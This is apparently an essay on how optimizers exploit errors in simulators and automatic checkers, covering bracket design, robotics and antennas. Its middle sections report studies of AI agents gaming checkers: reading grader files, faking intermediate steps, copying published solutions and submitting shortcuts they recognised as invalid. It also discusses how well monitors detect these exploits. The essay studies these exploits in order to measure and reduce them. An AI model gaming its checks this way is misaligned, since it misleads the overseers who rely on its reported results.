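With a correlation of 0.9, close agreement between two programs on the winner gives almost no information about its real quality. Two stress programs that use the same elements and the same table of alloy strengths could easily be that highly correlated. The drop also varies from design to design, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 when *ρ* is 0.2, so the average drop over several designs is a better guide than a single rerun.

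In principle, the team could divide the average drop by 1 − *ρ* to recover the whole overstatement, but they can learn *ρ* only by comparing both programs with measurements. The correlation measured on ordinary parts also may not hold for unusual ones. If both programs agree with experiments on thick walls but omit buckling, they will make exactly the same error on thin ones. But if the winner's score comes from a coding bug that only the first program has, the second will reveal the whole overstatement.

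The team could instead use both programs in the search and rank designs by their average score. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several imperfect measures as a topic for future work. In the example, the error's share of the winning score would drop from 20% to 13% with *ρ* = 0.2, but only to 19% with *ρ* = 0.9. The designs would be somewhat better with *ρ* = 0.2, but either way the team would have no unused program left to check them with.

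### Training a simulator against the policy that exploits it

Dann and colleagues propose accounting for exploitation when training a simulator. Simulators learned from data are usually trained to make their next-step predictions as accurate as possible on average over that data. The proposed method instead treats training as a game. One player chooses a policy (a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation) for which the simulated and real values differ as much as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest difference as small as possible.

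Searching over every policy would be impractical, so they break the problem into steps:

1. A *critic*, a separate neural network, learns to tell real next steps from simulated ones and so estimates where the simulator is wrong.
2. A policy trains in the real environment with the size of that error as its reward, so it seeks out the situations that the simulator predicts worst.
3. The data it collects there go into retraining the simulator, and the cycle repeats.

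They prove that the largest gap between real and simulated value is at most a constant times the most error that such an error-seeking policy could accumulate. If the gap is at most *ε* for every policy in some class, then the policy that does best in the simulator has a real value within 2*ε* of the best in that class, by the same argument as for brackets. In effect, their method tries to establish this uniform bound with data.

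Their guarantee for the iterative method has the form

largest value gap ≤ *γ* × *L* × *κ* × (average error found by the critic + the critic's own shortfall).

Here *γ* is the discount on future reward, *L* limits how sharply a policy's value can change between similar situations, and *κ* measures coverage, meaning that no policy in the class may visit any situation more than *κ* times as often as it occurs in the data. With invented values of *γ* = 0.9, *L* = 2, *κ* = 20 and a total error of 0.005, the gap is at most 0.18. But if one policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up only one ten-thousandth of the data, *κ* must be at least 50,000. The bound then rises to 450, which is too high to be useful. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is the critical bottleneck and that the guarantee is void without it.

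Using the policy to search for errors should improve coverage, but the theorem assumes good coverage and doesn't prove that the search achieves it. A separate result shows that the average gap over many rounds shrinks to that of the best simulator in the chosen family. If no simulator in that family represents buckling, more rounds won't add it.

They tested the method on standard control problems. In five of these, they deliberately underrepresented difficult situations, such as ground contact and joint limits, in the training data. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, though its average error on the pendulum problem was larger. In a second test, new policies trained purely in the method's simulators reached close to the best achievable performance on all four tasks. Policies trained in simulators learned the ordinary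 way, from data gathered by an agent seeking reward, failed on three of the four.

Both methods in the second test used a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulator. A learned model of a clean simulated world is probably easier to correct than a model of real metal, and nobody can physically test a million brackets. The idea could still help the bracket team choose its physical tests. If it can afford ten, it could use most of them on designs where two programs' predictions differ or where the shape is far from anything measured, then correct the program with the results before the final search.

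### A designer that understands the checker

All these models measure an optimizer's strength by how much it searches, and none of them includes a designer that understands the program that checks its work. In the bug example, a blind search needs about a thousand tries to trigger the bug once, but a designer that knows about the bug could trigger it on the first try or avoid it.

Manheim and Garrabrant put this situation in a separate, adversarial class, in which an agent knows which measure someone else will use to select and can submit designs whose measured score is tied to the agent's own goal. Their model is a brief sketch and doesn't predict how often this would succeed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how real quality changes as optimization continues, has a similar limitation. The models it tested were not powerful enough to manipulate the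 score deliberately, and it warns that its measured curves may not hold for models that are.

Some of the results above would not apply to a designer that knew the simulator's faults. The calculation for a second simulator would fail if the designer knew both programs, because it could pick an error they share, and *ρ* would in effect be 1. The curse and the tail theorems would no longer describe the selection, since the errors would not be random draws. The uniform bound would still hold because it covers every admissible design, including one chosen with full knowledge of the simulator's faults.

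## Experiments that make the optimizer stronger

Researchers can test directly whether a stronger optimizer does more harm. They give the optimizer more tries, a larger network or more time to reason, then record the score it optimizes (the *proxy*) and a separate measure of what they wanted. Most of these experiments use language models or simulated control tasks, where the second measurement costs far less than it would for a bracket, which has to be built.

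### Optimizing against a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) contains the most careful measurements. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the large model's scores to measure true quality.

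They tried two methods. In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is the same as trying *n* designs at random and keeping the winner. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The amount of optimization is the distance between the new distribution of answers and the original one, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* this equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the following curves fit the true score, counted from the original model's average:

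best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers and disappears at about 200 billion. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its prediction at *n* = 60,000.

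Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain the fall in true scores, so the team mostly attributes it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so true scores fell less when answers were optimized against them.

One result goes against the idea that a more capable optimizer exploits more. When the team replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true score hardly changed. The larger model started with better answers and had less to gain. This is weak evidence because the team compared only two sizes, but it suggests that searching more can have different effects from using a more capable searcher.

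The team also calculated the effect of collecting fresh judgments and retraining the proxy at regular intervals. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into *k* rounds adds *βd* log *k* to the true score in reinforcement learning. Dann and colleagues have a similar aim in retraining a simulator on the situations it predicts worst.

Later work mostly supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model GPT-4 judged true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

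*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data as a variable. With *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K*, performance grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further search brings no improvement, and more data helps very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the performance achieved with 100 comparisons would take 100 million.

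### Larger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the optimizer in more ways. They trained agents on four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*), using nine flawed proxy rewards in total. In their main experiment, they increased the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of those cases.

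In one traffic task, the proxy was the cars' average speed and the true measure was the average commute. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp so that the highway cars, which were far more numerous, kept their speed. This raised the proxy but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The small networks' behavior alone would have given little reason to expect this.

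Other kinds of strength also mattered. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Giving the pandemic agent better information through more infection testing lowered the true reward slightly. In *Riverraid*, longer training against a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues don't count that proxy among the harmful five, probably because they classified the proxies by the effect of network size. An experiment that varies only one kind of strength could therefore fail to reveal the problem.

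The proxy and the true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even when optimizing one harmed the other. This fits Dann and colleagues' warning about average accuracy.

But these results are nearly all specification gaming. The same simulator calculated both rewards, and stopping the merging car really does raise the average speed. The exception is a *Riverraid* task that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. Pan and colleagues don't say whether larger networks did this more often. In this task, larger networks generally flew better and earned more true reward.

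### A cheetah that overflowed its physics engine

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing a stronger optimizer on a physics simulator, in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. The method has dozens of settings, such as how fast the agent learns and how far ahead it plans, which experts usually choose by hand. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, describe the method as especially sensitive to these settings. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues used an automated search to choose them, and the resulting agents did better than those that experts had tuned.

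One test used a simplified two-legged cheetah in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and rewarded it for running fast. With the better settings, the cheetah gained so much speed that it caused an overflow and broke the simulation.

The body, task and engine were all standard, and other researchers had used them for years. The automated search gave the agent no information about MuJoCo's code. It only made the same kind of learner better at its task, and that was enough for the learner to reach an error that hadn't been a problem in ordinary use. So a stronger optimizer reached at least one simulator error that weaker ones couldn't.

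It is still a single case. The team wasn't studying exploits, so they didn't measure how the chance of an overflow rises with better tuning. They also had no measure of true performance separate from the score, because MuJoCo stood in for the real world. An overflow that breaks the simulation is also about the easiest exploit to notice.

### Current models and software evaluators

Most of the evidence on recent language models comes from agents doing programming or data tasks under an automatic evaluator, such as a test suite. Researchers call exploiting the evaluator *reward hacking*. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the model learns to produce work that scores well without meeting the real goal, and the result rarely looks like a total failure at the task.

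*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of optimizer strength. In each puzzle, the model reads descriptions of some trains and must give a general rule that separates those going east from those going west. The proxy is a program that checks whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passes. For the true measure, the team renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a general rule still works after the renaming and a list does not.

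GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, with the same puzzles and checker each time. These counts alone don't give the share of passing answers that were unsound, which also depends on how many puzzles the model solved properly at each setting. Harder puzzles also led to more shortcuts. Across all models, there were 40 on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest.

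The models that took shortcuts had been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Ability alone doesn't explain the shortcuts, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models took none. Helff and colleagues tested whether the training was the cause by training two copies of one model, each with a different checker. With the weak checker, a gap between proxy and true reward opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the checker that renamed the objects it stayed near zero.

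*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step data and programming tasks. A program the agent couldn't access recomputed the correct results, and a rule-based detector searched the logs for exploits such as reading the grader's files or faking an intermediate result. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also had the highest success rate, at 88.5%.

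Training seems to matter here too. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 was then trained mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in only 0.6% of runs. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman's harder tasks offered the same exploits as the standard ones but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rates for the two Claude models rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those last two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best support so far for the argument that exploit use depends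 on how hard the task is relative to the shortcut.

### Agents that recognize the shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead of the evaluator. Agents had to build a model that predicts values in a table. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. A hidden test set, in which every source was new, measured true performance.

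Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Among the seven agents, the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Typical prediction errors on the hidden data grew by about 1.0 in the runs labelled as hacking and by about 0.01 in the others. But the judges saw the hidden results, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their labels.

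The 57.1% may include ordinary optimization that happened to produce a solution that failed on the hidden data, because the judges' instructions counted that as hacking too. Using a source's past values is a normal statistical method, and it works if the same sources will come up again. Agents given the basic instructions were told to get the lowest error, but not that future data would come from new sources. Some of what the judges called hacking may therefore have been a reasonable guess about an ambiguous task.

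That explanation accounts for less of the result in the second half of the experiment, where the instructions warned against leaks and overlapping sources but the rate dropped only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents often submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the hacked runs showed some awareness of the shortcut. But an agent can be aware of a shortcut without thinking it illegitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid in 34.7% of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.1%. DeepSeek usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy. The Sonnet runs are more hopeful for the bracket team, because a reviewer who read the agent's notes would sometimes have had a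 warning.

### Successive generations of models

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared model generations directly in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. Language-model judges read the record of each attempt and decided whether the agent had earned the pass. An attempt counted as a violation only if it showed a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

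| Benchmark and developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The last column reverses the earlier rise in exploits within a single generation. Without it, the table would be strong evidence that exploits increase with capability. Part of the drop occurs because a model that stops exploiting a task often fails it, and failed tasks are left out of the calculation. But this accounts for only a little of the difference, since Fable 5 had violations in two thirds of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

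Most of the remaining drop was in one kind of exploit, in which the agent finds the published solution in a project's version history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. The developers may have trained the behavior away, or the agents may have lost access. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1's rate was higher than Fable 5's, at 3.0% against 1.5%, though that is probably a difference of one task.

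### Hardening the environment

Changing the environment has reduced exploits much more than telling agents not to exploit it. Thaman randomized intermediate results, verified each step, protected the grader and limited which files agents could read. The exploit rate dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. All four measures together worked better than any one alone.

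A patch can also fail without its developers noticing. In one of Luo and colleagues' three repairs, the first patch blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material, and the old exploit failed when replayed. But a readable copy remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the team removed the copy, another set of attempts produced an honest pass and no access to the protected material. Punch's physicists had the same problem with their carbon model. It is therefore worth rerunning the whole search after fixing a simulator, as well as retesting the old design.

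Hardening can also show how much of the apparent success was real. Another of the three repairs was to a task in which agents had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot from its geometry. Three models had passed by retrieving an existing description. After the team blocked network access, each model got three more attempts, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed.

### Frequency, subtlety and detection

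Researchers have measured how often optimizers use exploits much more than the other two concerns. More reasoning and harder tasks increased exploits. Larger networks increased them in some tasks but not in others, and newer models first used more exploits and then far fewer. These results don't fit a forecast that exploits will simply become more common with capability, or one that capable models will avoid them.

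There is very little evidence on whether stronger optimizers find subtler exploits. Helff and colleagues found that some answers using the train shortcut openly listed the trains, while others disguised the list as a general rule. They call the disguised form particularly concerning, and a hurried reader would miss it more easily, but they don't report whether it became more common with more reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that newer models exploited many tasks that older ones had solved honestly. For example, Fable 5 exploited 25 tasks that the older Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse was true of one task. But these exploits weren't subtle, because anyone who read the log would see that the model had copied a published solution. None of these studies fixed a measure of subtlety in advance and compared optimizers of different strength on it.

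Researchers have studied how well exploits can be detected, but nobody has plotted detection against the strength of the optimizer. Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Thaman found that when models showed their reasoning, it included an explicit rationale for 72% of exploits, so a reviewer who relied on that reasoning would miss the other 28%.

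Thaman also checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no exploits. That result is compatible with a true exploit rate of nearly 6% among unflagged runs. The rules flagged about 6.5% of runs in the ordinary environment, so they could have missed almost as many exploits as they caught.

Human reviewers don't always agree, even with a full record. Two members of Luo's team independently sorted 39 attempts into legitimate passes, unearned passes and deliberate exploits. They agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in every disagreement. The language-model judges matched the humans on all 31. Reviewers of the bracket would have less evidence. They would see a shape and perhaps an explanation, but no log showing where the design had benefited from an error.

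### From test suites to physics

Many of these exploits have no counterpart in a stress calculation. In Thaman's benchmark, over half consisted of skipping or faking required steps, or of finding answers in nearby files. An AI that only submits a drawing can't skip the engineers' calculation, and there is no answer key for it to find. If it runs the stress program itself and can edit the loads or the table of material strengths, the same risks apply. Reducing them requires access control, because a more accurate simulator wouldn't help.

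The train puzzles are a closer match. Their checker makes no mistakes in what it tests, but it tests too little, like a program that calculates stress but not buckling. The renaming trick might also carry over. A bracket's real strength doesn't depend on how it is oriented in the mesh, so engineers could rotate the shape, generate a new mesh and see whether the result changes. This could expose a design that depends on how its edges line up with the elements. It wouldn't expose a design that buckles, because the program doesn't calculate buckling in any orientation.

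Reward models also differ from physics programs in that they learn only from examples, so they have little basis for scoring an answer unlike those examples. The equations of elasticity still hold for shapes that nobody has measured, as long as their assumptions do. With a good stress program, true quality may therefore start to fall much later in the optimization, or never fall within the allowed designs. A machine-learned surrogate for such a program is more like a reward model, so I expect the fitted curves to be a better guide there.

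Planted shortcuts also don't test how often an optimizer would find an error on its own. The chance that a design relies on a simulator error is roughly the chance that the optimizer finds the error multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. *BAITBENCH* mostly measures the second factor, because its shortcuts were easy to find. Suppose an AI finds a usable error in only one project in a thousand and uses 60% of the errors it finds. Then 0.06% of its projects are affected. If a more capable successor finds one in every ten projects and uses only 5% of them, the figure rises to 0.5%, even though the successor is much less likely to use an error it finds. An evolutionary algorithm can't decline to use an error it finds, so the second factor can't be reduced.

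The missing experiment could adapt the OpenAI team's method of replacing human judges with a larger model. A coarse, simplified stress program could serve as the proxy, and a slower program with a fine mesh and fuller physics could serve as the true measure. Researchers could vary the number of tries, the range of allowed shapes and the optimizer's information about the coarse program, one at a time, and ask engineers to pick out the bad designs. The experiment would miss any error that both programs share, so someone would still have to build some of the brackets.

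## Designs optimized in simulation and then built

Roboticists, antenna engineers and protein designers have built many designs that an optimizer found in simulation, and some have published how many worked. These counts are the closest available measure of how often designs that pass in simulation fail when built, but they don't separate failures by cause. A robot may fall because the optimizer exploited a simulator error, or because the simulator modeled a motor inaccurately in a way that would have made any robot fall.

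### Sensor noise on a small wheeled robot

The roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" in 1992 that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested a version of this claim in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across, and built a simulator of it by fitting equations to measurements of its sensors and motors.

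The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to design small neural networks that steered the simulated robot. One task was to cover ground without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive toward a lamp. The team ran each task five times at each of three noise levels: no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. Each run tested 1,000 candidate networks. The team loaded the evolved networks into the real Khepera and rated out of 10 how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

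| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacles | Average match, lamp | Controllers marked 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6 of 10 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 | 8 of 10 |

The marks were subjective, the cutoff of 6 in the last column is arbitrary, and ten controllers per row is a small sample. But two of the failures show how the wrong amount of noise can mislead a search.

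One controller, evolved in a simulation without noise, always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the simulated room forever. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice. If each turn has an independent error of about 5 degrees, the heading is typically off by 20 degrees after 16 turns. The controller also couldn't sense anything on one side, so the real robot hit things once it drifted off its route.

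Another controller, evolved with double noise, relied on the extra noise. The robot had a light sensor on each side, and when it faced the lamp, both readings were just too weak to drive it forward. In the simulator, random noise raised both readings often enough to keep it moving. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Simulating more noise than the real robot has is therefore not a safe precaution, because the excess is a simulator error that a search can exploit.

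The right amount of noise removes exploits that need exact repetition, but it doesn't help with an error that is the same in every trial. This simulator ignored the height of objects, for example, so adding sensor noise would not have revealed a wall too low for the sensors to detect.

Jakobi and colleagues thought the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and they expected their approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings got more complex. They also describe an earlier project in which another team's Khepera controllers transferred badly but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. So a controller that fails may be quite close to one that works, and designers may be able to reach it if they can continue the search in the real world.

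### Searching for gaits that transfer

Walking robots are harder to simulate because every step is a collision. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, evolved gaits for a four-legged robot with eight motors. The gaits that scored best in simulation often performed badly on the robot. They proposed that such a search has a built-in conflict between scoring well in simulation and working on the robot, because the highest scores tend to come from physics that the simulator models badly.

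Their remedy was to give the search a second objective. It works as follows:

1. The evolutionary algorithm proposes gaits in simulation.
2. The researchers run a few of them on the real robot and measure how far the real movement departs from the simulated one.
3. A statistical model uses those measurements to predict the departure for gaits that nobody has run.
4. The algorithm then favors gaits that score well in simulation and also have a small predicted departure, and the cycle repeats.

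About ten experiments on the robot were enough to find efficient gaits that transferred to it from simulation. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the idea as making the optimizer aware of the simulation's limits. In the earlier notation, the second objective is an estimate of the size of *e*(*x*), learned from a few real measurements.

The method can remove an exploit that resembles one of the gaits already tested. It is much weaker against a new kind of exploit, since ten measurements provide little information about a gait unlike those measured. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) also object, in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, that methods like this limit the simulator to what it can already calculate accurately. A very good gait that the simulator models badly therefore stays undiscovered. That seems acceptable for the bracket,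 because a broken pump is worse than a missed weight saving.

### Varying the simulator during training

The most popular method today is *domain randomization*. Engineers train a robot's control policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in settings such as mass, bounciness and lighting. If *ξ* stands for one choice of these settings, the optimizer maximizes the average of *s*(*x*, *ξ*) over all the choices. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) classes this with methods that accept the gap and try to make the policy insensitive to it.

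*SimVLA* (2026) lists typical simulation settings for a robot working in kitchens. An object's mass varies between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms, and its restitution, a measure of how much it bounces, varies between 0.3 and 0.7. The camera's position varies by a few centimeters, and the stiffness of the cabinet hinges varies by a factor of 25.

An invented example shows how varying a simulator's settings can remove an exploit. Suppose a policy could earn 10 points by bouncing a cup into place, which works only if the cup's restitution (bounciness) is above 0.6, or 5 points by grasping it, which works at any setting. In a simulator fixed at 0.65, bouncing scores higher. If the restitution varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, bouncing works a quarter of the time and averages 2.5 points, so grasping scores higher. But if a successful bounce earned 30 points, bouncing would average 7.5 and still beat grasping.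 A policy can have the best average and still fail most of the time, so a careful team would also check the worst settings.

Randomization also can't remove an error that every version of the simulation shares. If the program pushes overlapping objects apart too hard, it does so at every mass and restitution. *Physical AI* makes the same point about an automated form of the method. That form widens or narrows each setting's range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of the range, but it adapts only the settings that someone chose to vary.

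That automated form produced a well-known robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. On a cube that needed 15 face rotations, the hand succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces, and in 2 of 10 when the system estimated them from camera images. The hand and its physics were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from vision, though with ten trials each it could be chance. Failures of this sort shouldn't count against stress programs, because a part such as a bracket doesn't depend on a camera.

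Current results vary widely by task. *AffordSim* (2026) tested simulation-trained policies on putting a banana on a plate, with ten real-world trials per setting. The best policy, a general-purpose robot model called Pi 0.5, succeeded once when the objects' positions had not varied in training, three times when they had varied over 10 centimeters, five times at 20 centimeters, and four times at 30. The wider ranges also came with more training examples, up to 2,700 instead of 300, which may explain part of the improvement. One of the five methods tested never succeeded.

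*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 10,000 real trials of two-armed robots whose policies had trained only in simulation. Varying the table's height and the camera's position improved transfer more than varying textures or lighting. More realistic images and physics also helped, but the gains shrank as the simulator improved. These results partly support the sceptics, who expect better simulators to reduce the problem, but they also suggest that realism alone won't remove it.

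Jin and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning in the simulator made the policies more robust to new objects and surroundings, especially when combined with randomization. More optimization against an imperfect simulator therefore doesn't always make transfer worse. The extra training here started from a policy learned from demonstrations, so it refined sensible behavior rather than searching from scratch.

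### Correcting the simulator

Another approach is to find and fix the simulator's errors. Collins, Howard and Leitner moved a real robot arm through set motions, recorded it with 24 cameras accurate to a millimeter, and repeated the motions in several popular simulators at mostly default settings. The simulators reproduced the arm's own movement well but didn't reliably predict what happened when it touched things, and no physics engine was best at everything.

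In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) then used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the simulators to match such recordings. In one pushing task, the best default simulator had an average error of 0.18, and the best tuned one 0.05. In another task, the simulator PyBullet had an error of 491 with default settings and 0.05 after tuning. If these figures are in meters, 491 is almost exactly how far an object falls in ten seconds, so the simulated object may have dropped off the table or through it.

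Tuning can correct wrong numbers, such as a coefficient of friction, but it can't add missing physics. It can also hide missing physics if a false friction value happens to compensate for it in the recorded motions. Missing physics would explain why different engines still did better at different tasks after tuning, although limited computing time may be part of the reason. When the team tuned 57 settings instead of 31, some of the best results got worse.

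A finer simulation doesn't necessarily help either. *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* (Aoshima and Servin, 2024) compared simulations of a 15-tonne loader with recordings of the real machine filling its bucket with gravel. The gap was about 10% and depended only weakly on the resolution of the soil and the time steps. This suggests that most of the error came from the physical model, so refining the mesh wouldn't expose it. Aoshima and Servin also optimized a controller in a fast simulator and moved it to a much finer one, where it lost about 5% of its performance. That loss is reassuringly small, given that the two simulators differed by about 15%, but nobody ran this controller on the real loader.

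The clearest evidence that exploits can spoil a whole set of results comes from robot navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues (2020) ran the same navigation agents in a simulated copy of a laboratory and on a robot in the real one. With the settings used in a public competition the year before, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so simulated success barely predicted which agent was better. They traced this largely to one exploit. The simulator let agents slide along walls they hit, and the agents had learned to use this as a shortcut through spaces where a robot would get stuck. After they tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84.

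This case is harder to dismiss than Sims's swimmers because the simulator was modern and widely used, several agents had learned the same exploit, and their scores didn't look absurd. Tests on a real robot were needed to show how badly the simulator ranked the agents.

Engineers can also look for exploits with an independent simulator. Eaton evolved movements for the Nao, a small humanoid robot, in one simulator and then ran the successful ones in another to remove those that depended on unrealistic physics (*Bridging the Reality Gap*, 2016, as described by Collins, Howard and Leitner). The remaining movements did better on the real robot, but only after some human help to correct an instability. As the earlier calculation showed, the value of this check depends on how similar the two simulators' errors are, and nobody seems to have measured that similarity for robot simulators.

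### Keeping the search close to real experience

In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) left the simulator's errors in place and restricted what the optimizer could do. Their robot, an arm with a many-fingered hand, had to pour and to grasp, push and turn objects. They report that unrestricted reinforcement learning in simulation often produces unnatural finger motions that don't work on a real hand, even for simple grasping.

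The team started with a policy trained on real robot data. The policy computes an action from the robot's sensor readings and a random input, and different random inputs produce different actions. The team froze this policy and used the simulator only to learn which inputs to give it. The optimizer could therefore choose the best of the actions the policy had learned from real data, but it could hardly create new ones. The full method also allows a small correction to each action, for precision.

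This differs from the more common penalty on any departure from the original behavior. Suppose the original policy takes a slow route 90% of the time and a fast one 10%. Always taking the fast route is a large departure, with a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, so a penalty discourages it. Yu and colleagues allow it without penalty because the original policy already takes the fast route sometimes. They forbid routes that the original policy never takes, such as one through a barrier that the simulator leaves out.

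Across eight real tasks, the average success rate rose from 37.8% with the original policy to 89.9% with a search that could barely leave the region covered by real data. The best competing method reached 59.5%.

Some exploits could still occur. An ordinary finger movement may occur where the simulator models contact incorrectly, or a series of familiar actions may produce an unfamiliar result. The method also can't discover a kind of grip that the original policy never produces. This limitation matters for the argument about superhuman designers because people would want a superhuman AI mainly for designs that nobody has tried.

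### The ST5 antenna

The record for antennas is more encouraging. In the early 2000s, NASA was preparing Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites. Each needed a radio antenna that fit in a small space and worked over a wide range of angles. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe the work in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

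The team used two evolutionary algorithms to design antennas made of bent and joined pieces of wire. The simulator was the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, an established program that divides a wire into short segments and computes the current in each from the laws of electromagnetism. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Then NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the antenna requirements. The team adjusted how the algorithms scored designs, evolved new antennas in less than a month, and built and tested one. Antennas of that design flew on all three satellites in March 2006.

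A design with an odd shape can still be within the range where a simulator is accurate. The antenna looks like a badly bent paper clip, and an engineer might well have rejected it on appearance. But each part of it was ordinary metal wire in open space, and the equations for the current in a wire hold whichever way it bends. The calculation also needed few uncertain numbers, because it didn't involve friction, impact or soil.

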